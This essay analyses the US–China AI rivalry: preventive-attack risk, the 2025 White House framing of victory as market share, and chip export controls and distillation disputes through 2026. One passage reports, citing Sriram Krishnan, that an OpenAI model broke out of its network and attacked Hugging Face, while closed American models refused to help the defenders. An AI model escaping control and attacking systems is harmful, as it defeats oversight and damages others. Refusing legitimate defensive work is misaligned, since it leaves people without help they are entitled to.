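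Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that states will sometimes risk nuclear war to avoid falling decisively behind. But Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues during the crisis that the Soviet missiles in Cuba hardly changed the military balance. Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war anyway, partly because he thought the missiles would damage American credibility and his own position at home. So leaders may take such risks over a much smaller shift than the one a race for superintelligence would threaten. On the other hand, Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strike that several of his advisers wanted, and ended the crisis with a bargain.

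The most direct examination of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. They ask whether states would use force to deny a rival the advantages of AGI or to keep those advantages for themselves. A country that reached AGI first might attack a rival that was about to catch up, so winning the race would not necessarily end the danger. In their account, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will change the balance of power quickly and that the first country to have it will stay ahead.

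That belief alone is not enough. Mueller emphasises that deterrence would also have to fail, meaning leaders would have to conclude that force would probably work, with consequences they could accept. He notes that wars between states are rare and that leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large. Burdette and Demelash therefore think a preventive attack is much less likely than Hendrycks and his co-authors do.

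The revised version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, discusses pressures for "preventive military action", whereas the earlier abstract referred to preventive war. The broader phrase fits the evidence better. Mueller thinks leaders are easiest to deter from a major war, because the losses would be obvious, and hardest to deter from a small attack that they expect to keep secret. The most likely path to war would therefore start with sabotage that its planners considered safe, followed by discovery, retaliation and a crisis that neither government wanted. The nuclear balance deters such sabotage less than it deters open war.

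### Taiwan

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions, making a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Such a war seems more plausible than an attack on the American mainland. China already has military plans for Taiwan and a political reason to use them, and a war there would interrupt chip supplies to American companies whether or not that was the aim.

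AI could also worsen a war that began for other reasons. Mueller notes that if the two countries went to war over Taiwan's political status, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions.

AI could also change the military balance around Taiwan without giving anyone global dominance. Fearon thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the first stage of an invasion, if China got the technology first. He expects AGI to help defenders more in the long run, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. His auction is less reassuring about Taiwan than about conquest. Neither country is likely to invade the other's mainland, but both care a great deal about Taiwan, and neither knows how much risk the other would accept for it.

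Framing the rivalry as a contest for market share would not remove this danger. The world needs Taiwan's chips to serve customers as well as to train a superintelligence, so a government that wanted only commercial success would still want to control the supply.

### What a change of framing could alter

A change of framing most directly affects how much a government expects to lose. In the table, nobody has a reason to attack a rival that will win only customers, even when the rival's success is nearly certain. Mueller similarly advises the leader of the race to "avoid overselling" the military and coercive potential of AGI to a rival that already feels insecure. Frelinger and Mueller blame the danger of an all-out race on the expectation that its first winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

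RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recasts the sprint to AGI as a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. This is close to the market-share framing, but it emphasizes domestic use more than sales abroad. No single project would decide such a race, so a worried rival would have nothing to attack.

Washington has limited control over the message. Mueller observes that AI companies are much louder on the subject than the government and attract investment by promising extraordinary results. He also expects foreign governments to trust actions over words when the two conflict. A president who talked about sales while funding a secret superintelligence project would probably not reassure Beijing, and the discovery of the project could make matters worse.

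A new framing also affects how officials interpret what they see. If Chinese leaders thought of AI as a branch of trade, they might see a huge American data centre as a commercial investment, which would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. But if an intelligence explosion began, their confidence that they faced a threat could jump from near zero to near certainty within weeks, leaving them little time to think.

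Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, raised a question about the RAND work on preventive attack. If belief in powerful AI makes an attack likely, should experts explain the technology fully to policymakers or mostly avoid the subject? Keeping quiet might prevent an attack based on exaggerated fears. But it would make agreements such as the one Katzke and Futerman propose impossible, since governments will not agree to refrain from building something they think no one can build.

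Framing has much less influence on whether an attack would work, which depends on how well a country has protected and dispersed its AI industry. It also cannot change the damage nuclear weapons would do, though it may change how each side expects the other to respond to sabotage. When American officials describe AI as essential to national survival, they commit themselves to a severe response. This may deter an attack, but it may also make the crisis harder to end if an attack happens.

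## 2025: the White House defines winning as market share

In 2025 two White House advisers defined victory in the AI race in commercial terms. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, named a share of the world market that would count as winning. Sriram Krishnan, who worked with him, said the government measured its success by market share. Analysts worried about preventive war would have welcomed this change of language, but the two advisers had other reasons for it. They and the rest of the government also kept talking about dominance.

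### The 80% test

Sacks proposed his test in a speech in Washington on 10 June 2025. He said the United States would have won if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" five years later, MeriTalk reported. In Pittsburgh on 15 July, he said that if Huawei held 80% of the market instead, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025).

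Sacks applied the same number to computing power in June and to market share in general in July. A Chinese model running on Nvidia chips in Brazil would raise America's share of computing power but lower its share of models. Krishnan wanted the world to use American technology at every layer. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported that he told a Politico conference on 16 September that the world should use American chips and models, not Chinese ones. The next day, he told Axios that market share was the metric.

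A contest over market share has no sudden end. If American companies held 60% of the market in 2030, the United States would have neither won nor lost by Sacks's definitions, and its companies could try to sell more the following year. A gradual fall from 80% to 60% of the market is very different from the sudden loss of power that leads to war in Fearon's and Powell's models.

### Selling the stack abroad

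The policy came before the slogan. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. After leaving government, Krishnan gave a similar account on the podcast *Law, disrupted*. He said that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 he met ambassadors who were angry that Washington would not sell their countries what a teenager in America could buy.

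On the same day, the department warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train or run Chinese models. American chips became easier to buy in friendly countries and Chinese chips became riskier to use, and both changes would tend to raise America's share.

The administration turned this into a general policy on 23 July with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, science adviser Michael Kratsios, acting national security adviser Marco Rubio and Sacks proposed exporting the whole technology stack to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". They wrote that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error" and would send those countries to America's rivals. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security commented in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that Biden's officials had relied mostly on restricting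 chips, and that Trump's were now promoting American technology overseas.

Trump signed an executive order the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which told the Commerce Department to set up an export programme within 90 days. Groups of companies propose packages of chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who will build, own and run the data centres, and asks for specific federal help. The department picks the best proposals in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The chosen groups get priority access to government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk, but must still obey American export controls.

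This resembles the subsidised export rivalry that Brander and Spencer described in 1985. Cheap government credit lets an American group undercut a Chinese one, and Beijing can respond with cheap credit of its own. The White House estimated in its National Security Strategy of November 2025 that China had used its trade surpluses to lend perhaps $1.3 trillion to its trading partners. Both governments could spend a great deal this way without frightening each other, and buyers in other countries would pay less.

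Krishnan's example of the strategy was an agreement with the United Arab Emirates to build data centres aligned with the United States and fill them with American chips. A country that buys the whole package may find it expensive to change suppliers later. Vivek Chilukuri, another CNAS researcher, pointed out that foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud companies. He saw a tension between calling publicly for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. If he is right, the language of decisive advantage reduces American companies' sales.

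It is hard to tell how much the market-share framing caused any of these policies. The administration repealed the diffusion rule four weeks before Sacks's 80% speech and almost three months before he published his fullest argument about the pace of AI. Industry executives had criticised the rule, and chipmakers stood to gain from its repeal whatever officials believed about AGI. Krishnan, however, recalls that he and Sacks arrived in January 2025 already convinced that the Biden administration had thought only about existential risk and had wrongly kept technology from allies. His account puts the framing before the policies, but he took part in the events and was recalling them a year and a half later.

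### Why there would be no finish line

Sacks made his fullest argument in a post on X on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks began by saying that "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster, had predicted that the leading model would rapidly improve itself, leave all its competitors behind and become a superintelligence.

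He thought the opposite was happening. The best models got similar scores on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths, such as coding or mathematics. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, offered 80 to 90% of the capability for 10 to 20% of the cost. He called the situation "Goldilocks" and wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building". He expected many specialised applications to capture the value that others thought would go to a single superintelligence.

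If this is right, being first with the best model isn't worth much, because someone else will match it within months. Having the world's developers routinely use your products is worth more. Developers write software for the chips that most data centres have, which makes those chips more attractive to the next buyer. A model that thousands of companies have adapted to their own work can become a standard. Sacks told his June audience that diffusion is how technology companies win, but that regulators had treated it as "a dirty word".

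Krishnan was blunter about AGI, writing soon after GPT-5 came out that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, had already complained in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that a "race to market share" faction was persuading Washington to dismiss the prospect of further progress. He answered Krishnan in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, arguing that GPT-5 was poor evidence that bigger models had stopped improving, because it was about as good as the existing trend predicted and OpenAI had designed it to use computing power efficiently.

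Mowshowitz agreed that Krishnan had a point if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But even Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years. That means between 2033 and 2040, after the date on which Sacks proposed to measure market share. Even if Sacks is right about the five years he had in mind, the United States and China could still face a race for decisive advantage afterwards.

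Sacks's evidence also has a gap. He pointed to five American companies that were close together, which shows that none was pulling away from the others. All five could still have been speeding up together, or have been well ahead of China. Sacks did concede that the race was "highly dynamic" and might change.

The claim that customers stay with a technology once they adopt it is also doubtful. Mowshowitz had changed his main model several times that year. The three leading American laboratories ran their models on three different kinds of chip, made by Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and he thought users barely noticed. Axios recalled in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* that Google came to dominate web search after the industry already seemed well established. If users move this easily, a large share in 2025 does not guarantee a large share in 2030, which weakens the case for rushing to win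 customers and makes losing them less frightening.

Krishnan sounded different in July 2026, less than a month after leaving the White House, when he told *Law, disrupted* that "we are riding this exponent" and that the next 18 months or two years would be critical. By then Anthropic had built a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the administration wanted to see the most capable systems before their release. AI has improved so quickly since August 2025 that Krishnan's "proven wrong" judgment now looks premature.

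### Commerce and influence as the stated reasons

In the Goldilocks post, Sacks took the phrase "balance of power" from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance among many combinations of people and AI instead of one dominant AGI that destroys humanity. Sacks himself worried in the post that a government and a monopoly would join forces to censor and control people. He was not discussing peace between states, nuclear deterrence, or how China might react to American policy.

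In June he did say that losing the AI race would affect the economy and the military and alter the world's balance of power "in a very unfavorable way". He wanted a balance that favoured America, which is a different aim from a balance in which neither side has reason to strike first. Krishnan told Axios his reasons were economic dominance and national security. In the export order, Trump cited growth, relationships with allies and "continued technological dominance".

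No official argued in these statements that a contest for customers is less likely to lead to war. Officials may have said so in private or in less prominent interviews, but it was not part of their main public case for the policy.

The National Security Strategy is the closest the White House came to arguing that competing for market share promotes stability. Its chapter on Asia is titled "Win the Economic Future, Prevent Military Confrontation". In this account, strong deterrence makes room for disciplined economic policy, which then funds more deterrence. The first Trump administration made much the same argument in 2017. By this reasoning, China keeps the peace because it respects American strength, whereas the stability argument for market share is that China has less to fear.

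People outside the government, including Karl Mueller and other RAND researchers, have made the stability argument more directly. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argue for a foreign policy of restraint. They think nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat". A gap in AI would matter, they argue, only if it grew large enough to undermine American security.

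Lonergan and Jensen want Washington to concentrate on its own economy and use punitive trade measures less. They cite the export controls on critical minerals that China briefly imposed during a trade dispute as an example of what such measures can provoke. They share some of the White House's interest in commerce but don't propose market share as the test of winning. They expect several centres of AI power and accept that outcome, whereas Sacks would consider it a defeat if most of the world ran on Huawei.

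Sacks's reasoning supports the case for stability in one respect, though he did not draw that conclusion himself. If capabilities spread quickly and no model stays ahead for long, neither country faces the sudden loss of power that makes an early attack tempting. This would reassure Chinese leaders only if they shared his view of the technology.

### Dominance in the same documents

A Chinese official reading the Action Plan would find the language of decisive advantage well before the export policy. On the first page, Trump states that the country must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, Sacks and his co-signatories compare the contest to the space race, which they say America won. That comparison suits a race to AGI much better than a contest for customers, because the race to the Moon had a finish line that only one country could cross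 first.

Sacks told the launch event that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable" (Goldman, 2025, *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*), which suggests he had more than lost sales in mind. Krishnan spoke of "an insurmountable lead" the day before he told Axios about market share.

The policies were mixed too. The White House wanted to export to allies but deny advanced computing power to "foreign adversaries". It proposed using features in the chips to check which country they were in, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It threatened tariffs if allies sold China what America would not. It also asked the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which suggests it was worried about rivals' capabilities as well as their sales.

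The *AI Action Plan* describes the rewards of having the largest AI ecosystem as "economic and military benefits", but the wording on the government's web page for the plan is "economic and security benefits". Nobody has explained the difference, which may be an editing accident.

In the National Security Strategy that November, the White House listed American standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing among the country's vital interests, which fits the market-share framing. It also named AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power", and called for a military balance favourable to the United States and its allies. Yet it also wrote that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself". That statement would reassure Chinese leaders far more than anything Sacks said about customers,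 if they believed it. They had reason to doubt it, because the White House had announced a race for "global dominance" in AI four months earlier.

The market-share framing also depended heavily on two people, and both soon left. Sacks left his post in March 2026 to co-chair Trump's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported. Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of June, according to The Jerusalem Post. In August the White House (2026) issued a strategy on scientific competition "as it relates to military capabilities" and warned in it that foreign states were seeking to challenge American "military dominance". One would expect a national security document to stress the military, so this is only slight evidence that the White House had lost interest in market share.

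### Who is ahead depends on what one counts

In *AI's global race in the dark*, published the week of the Action Plan, Axios complained that the race had no clear prize or finish line and that experts could not even agree which of two models was smarter. Even in market share, which should be easier to measure, the leader depends on what is counted, and some of those measures are poor indicators of security.

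American companies are far ahead in computing power. The Hudson Institute's estimates of chip production in 2026 imply that they account for about 98 or 99% of the combined output of American companies and Huawei. Including other Chinese chipmakers would lower the American share, but it would still be well above 80%. By Sacks's June test, the United States could lose more than a tenth of the market by 2030 and still win.

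A country's share of chip sales does not show who controls the chips, however. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power. The United States has 70 and other countries have 20, all on American chips. China has the remaining 10, on its own chips. American companies then sell another 20 units abroad.

| Where the extra 20 units go | American share of world computing power | American computing power relative to China's |
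|---|---|---|
| No sale | 90% | 7 to 1 |
| The Gulf states | 92% | 7 to 1 |
| China | 92% | 2.3 to 1 |

The two sales have the same effect on market share, but a military planner in either country would consider them very different. In his June speech, Sacks said he wanted both a large market share and "a large compute differential" over China. Selling chips to China, which the administration began to allow in limited quantities that summer, can increase US market share while shrinking that differential.

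Krishnan suggested tracking use by counting tokens. Google reported in July 2025 that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 32 trillion a day. Chinese officials put national use at more than 30 trillion a day at the end of June. If the two counts are comparable, which they may well not be, Google alone was processing about as many tokens as all of China. A token from a tiny model also counts the same as one from the best model, and nobody can count the tokens from models that people download and run on their own computers.

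Chinese models do better among developers who can choose freely. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, found that Chinese open models supplied about 13% of its tokens on average over the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Differences in language and culture evidently did not deter these developers, though Axios had cited them in predicting that America and its allies would "never just switch over" to Chinese suppliers. The use of a model matters to security mainly when a foreign company runs it on its own machines, because the company can then see what customers type and can cut them off.

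American companies' largest lead is in revenue. OpenAI said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, while MiniMax, one of the first Chinese model developers to sell shares to the public, reported about $53 million for the first nine months of that year. This comparison overstates the American lead, because Alibaba and ByteDance earn money from AI inside much larger businesses and Chinese companies give many of their models away. Revenue still matters because it pays for the data centres and research behind the next generation of models, which makes it a rough guide to who can afford to keep competing. Krishnan used a similar measure in 2026 when he cited the market value of American AI companies as proof of their lead.

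China leads in downloads of open models. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, and found that Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open models were beating American ones in both capability and use. A year later Krishnan judged that American open models were close to the Chinese ones but probably not ahead.

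Downloads bring the developer little money or power. A Chinese company can't switch off a model that an American has already copied, or read what the user asks it, although the White House did want tests for hidden backdoors. In July 2026, by Krishnan's account, an OpenAI model broke out of its network and attacked Hugging Face. The leading closed American models refused to help with the defence because the requests looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, which "did a great job". Krishnan regretted that the model was not American, but its free release had helped an American company defend itself.

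## 2025 to 2026: did commercial rivalry calm relations?

The chip trade is the closest thing to a test of the argument that competing for market share is calmer than racing for dominance. If the argument is right, Beijing should have softened its stance when Washington allowed chip sales and hardened it when Washington blocked them. The Trump administration allowed sales twice and blocked them twice between April 2025 and November 2026. But this is a poor test, because the two governments were also fighting over tariffs and minerals.

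### The H20 ban and the price of lifting it

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the limits that the Commerce Department tightened in October 2023. The chip is more useful for running AI models than for training them. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought this had probably happened already, since Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

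China's response to the ban is impossible to separate from its response to Trump's tariffs, which had started a trade war days earlier. On 4 April Beijing had begun to require export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles. Within weeks some Western carmakers were short of magnets. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May and lifted the restrictions in early July, after Beijing agreed to speed up mineral exports.

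The H20 ban ended in much the same way. Nvidia said on 14 July that Washington would grant the licenses. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th-best AI chip* (2025). He also gave the commercial reason that America should stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips", as Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025). The same day David Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and spoke of taking market share from Huawei, as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025).

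The administration therefore explained the same decision both as an exchange for magnets and as a way to win customers. Sacks was already in the White House when the ban began, so his views were not enough to prevent it, and nobody can tell whether they would have ended it without the magnet shortage.

In August the administration also announced that it would take 15% of Nvidia's proceeds from H20 sales to China. Late that month Fortune (2025) reported that a few Chinese customers had licenses, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from these sales in the latest quarter and the government had published no regulation on the 15% payment.

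### Beijing turns the chips down

By then China was the reluctant side. Lutnick had said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", a poor choice of word given that China had fought two wars over British opium. *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese leaders found the remark "insulting" and that officials told technology companies to halt H20 orders. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. In September the regulator told companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China.

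The insult probably only hastened this, since China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the refusal might be a bargaining position. Trump was known to like a deal, and China's apparent indifference had strengthened the American case for selling. Beijing may also have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei.

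Governments shut out foreign goods for ordinary protectionist reasons, so Beijing's refusal of the H20 doesn't prove that it saw the chip as a threat. But the refusal counts against the market-share argument, because Beijing responded to Washington's offer to sell by limiting how much Chinese companies would depend on American suppliers.

### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by companies already on them. The change took effect immediately (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"*, 2025) and restricted subsidiaries that had been trading legally the day before.

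China's Commerce Ministry responded on 9 October, citing national security, as BIS had. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, even when shipping them between two other countries. It would refuse licenses for military users and decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Washington had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

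Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. When he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, they agreed to suspend the ownership rule and the new rare-earth controls for a year.

This is the clearest case of action and reaction in the period, but ten days is a short time to write such elaborate rules, so the ministry had probably prepared them in advance, perhaps to have something to trade at the leaders' meeting. The two governments settled after each found that the other could stop its factories, and any change in how either side described the contest had little to do with it.

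### The H200 and its conditions

In early December, with the truce in place, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a 25% fee. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security, as Babic and Wong recount in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. It scores about 15,800 on total processing performance (TPP), the measure that American regulators use, while the H20 scores about 2,400.

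The terms appeared in January, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would stop refusing such sales by default and judge each application for chips below a TPP of 21,000 if the exporter met certain conditions:

- American customers would face no delays, and production for China would take no factory capacity from them
- total shipments to China would stay below half the number of the same chip shipped to American customers
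- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep out banned users
- an independent laboratory in the United States would check the chips before export

The testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan through the United States, where Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on them that month.

BIS justified all this by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and said the conditions would help to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. It was opening a market and defending a lead in the same document. The volume limit protects that lead poorly because it doesn't tie China's total computing power to America's. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, regardless of what other chips either country owned. The previous August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had written to Lutnick proposing a stricter formula,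 under which Washington would sell only chips slightly better than China's own and hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's.

By May 2026 BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government still had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Sales reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) took this as a sign that the licensing arrangement might not last. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

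The quarter's sales to China were about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported. They mattered more to China, because sales that are trivial as market share can still change what the buyer is able to do. If each chip cost $30,000, China received about 80,000 H200s. The Hudson Institute counts chip production in B300s, and an H200 has very roughly a third of a B300's computing power, so the shipment equalled about 27,000 B300s. That is between 17% and 43% of what the institute expected Huawei to make in all of 2026.

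### Copied models and China's own export list

In 2026 the dispute spread from chips to models, and in particular to distillation, in which a developer cheaply trains a model on the answers of a better one. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It complained that they were stealing its work and warned that the copies might lack safeguards against misuse. By November The Business Times was describing an American "distillation crackdown" that threatened Chinese model development.

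AI models differ from ordinary exports because customers can use a model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. A company that sells access widely therefore also gives its rivals a way to catch up. A crackdown on distillation protects American revenue, but it also removes one of China's peaceful ways of keeping pace. If, as Katzke and Futerman argued, a rival has less reason to use force when it can copy, the crackdown could give China more reason to do so.

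China also moved to restrict exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that, according to officials, most AI technology would stay freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites and apps, as well as technology that is already public. Chinese companies could therefore keep winning foreign users while the state controlled who received the underlying know-how. American chip policy has much the same aim. Nobody has shown that the draft was a response to any particular American measure.

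### The rule on overseas data centres

Under the H200 rule, a Chinese company could apply to bring the chips into China, yet BIS would by default refuse to let it install the same chips in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that its license requirement applied to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese laboratory could still train its models by renting American chips in somebody else's data centre.

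BIS restricted this in November. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H200s, and linked sites count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. BIS also began requiring licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

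BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing controls, and that Washington still wanted "global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The exception helps American cloud companies against local competitors, so the rule has a commercial side. But the rule puts five countries in something like the second-tier position that angered foreign governments under Biden's diffusion rule.

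BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen this before.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, as China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) noted, so it could retaliate by letting the ban resume. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Yet Trump and Xi held a conspicuously warm summit in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect.

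### What the sequence can show

| American move | What China did next | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Kept its limits on rare earths | The limits answered tariffs and came before the ban |
| H20 licenses, July 2025 | Discouraged purchases | Support for Huawei, or bargaining for a better chip |
| Wider blacklists, September 2025 | Imposed sweeping rare-earth controls | A wish for leverage before the leaders met |
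| H200 approval, December 2025 | Bought slowly and in limited amounts | Domestic industrial policy |
| Overseas data-centre rule, November 2026 | Threatened countermeasures, welcomed Trump | A hope that Trump would restrain his own officials |

The right-hand column is plausible in every row, so none of these episodes isolates the effect of selling or withholding chips. The H200 decision also came more than a month after relations improved in October 2025, when the two leaders agreed their truce, so the sale may have been a result of the thaw. The leaders later extended the truce to 10 January 2027, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Most of the period after October 2025 was therefore calm for reasons that may have had little to do with AI.

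Still, the record counts against the simplest version of the market-share argument, in which sales build trust. Washington twice allowed sales it had been blocking, and each time Beijing held its own companies back from buying. The record also counts against the idea that chip controls lead quickly to confrontation, since all the known retaliation was economic. That second point is weaker than it looks, because theories of preventive war predict an attack when a state fears a sudden and lasting defeat, and there is very little evidence that Chinese leaders expected the H20 ban to cause one.

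Analysts disagree about how much damage the controls originally did. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues in The Cairo Review that they have made conflict more likely, including over Taiwan. If Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI on Taiwanese-made chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Responding to a similar worry, Toner said that Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that Washington would try to cut it off, and that its reaction to the first chip controls was "not very escalatory". If Toner is right, the controls mostly confirmed a suspicion Beijing already had, which a few quarters of licensed sales would be unlikely to dispel.

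The decisions also do not follow neatly from the framing. Sacks was in office for the H20 ban and for both approvals. He and Krishnan had left before the November rule, which fits the idea that the market-share framing had been holding back stricter controls, as does the growing pressure from a Congress that Democrats had just won. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a steady expansion of the controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", under presidents who described the contest differently.

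### Chips sold for profit also serve armies

A seller cannot easily tell what a customer will do with a chip. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2025) objected to the H20 decision on military grounds, comparing it to President Truman giving the Soviet Union nuclear material to make more and better bombs. She wrote that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the US and Chinese militaries.

The comparison is too strong, since enriched uranium has few civilian uses and a data-centre chip has thousands. Toner pointed out that drones and other weapons mostly carry much smaller chips, so controls on data-centre hardware are an odd way to weaken an army. But armed forces also use large computers to design weapons, which was one of the Commerce Department's reasons for the 2022 controls. Toner thinks the controls make most sense as a way to slow China's progress on the most advanced AI, and that the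 thinking behind them has since shifted again, to the view that "as long as we're selling them chips, we're winning".

Mowshowitz has argued most forcefully that what matters is which country has the chips, not how much the seller earns. He reasons that Nvidia can sell everything it makes at a good profit elsewhere, so each chip sold to China is one that an American or allied customer doesn't get. Selling to China to preserve a lead in making chips therefore gives up the computing power that made the lead worth having.

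Sacks and Nvidia answer that China will get its chips somehow, and that the United States is better off if China runs on American hardware than if it builds its own. They argue that every sale Huawei loses leaves it with less money to spend on catching up. Huang added in a July 2025 interview with CNN that China's armed forces would not rely on American technology, because Washington could restrict it at any time.

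Beijing's conduct weakens the argument that selling American chips to China keeps it dependent. Beijing protected Huawei's market both when American chips were available and when they were banned, so sales did not remove the incentive to build a Chinese alternative. Mowshowitz had predicted this, arguing that China was already pushing its chip industry as hard as it dared. Toner would instead keep China dependent by withholding chipmaking machines, which only a handful of companies can supply. She believes Beijing resents losing the machines less than losing the chips themselves.

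The risk to stability comes from what each government infers from the other's purchases. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, extends Jervis's point that the security dilemma is worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Kot argues that the ability to tell them apart depends on a country's institutions as well as on the technology. Foreigners are less likely to believe that a technology is for civilian use when the state can direct private companies and the same firms supply the armed forces. In Kot's account, Washington approved exports for civilian use in the 1990s but stopped distinguishing between civilian and military use as Xi's policies drew companies and the military together. Kot bases this argument on a single case and warns against reading too much into it.

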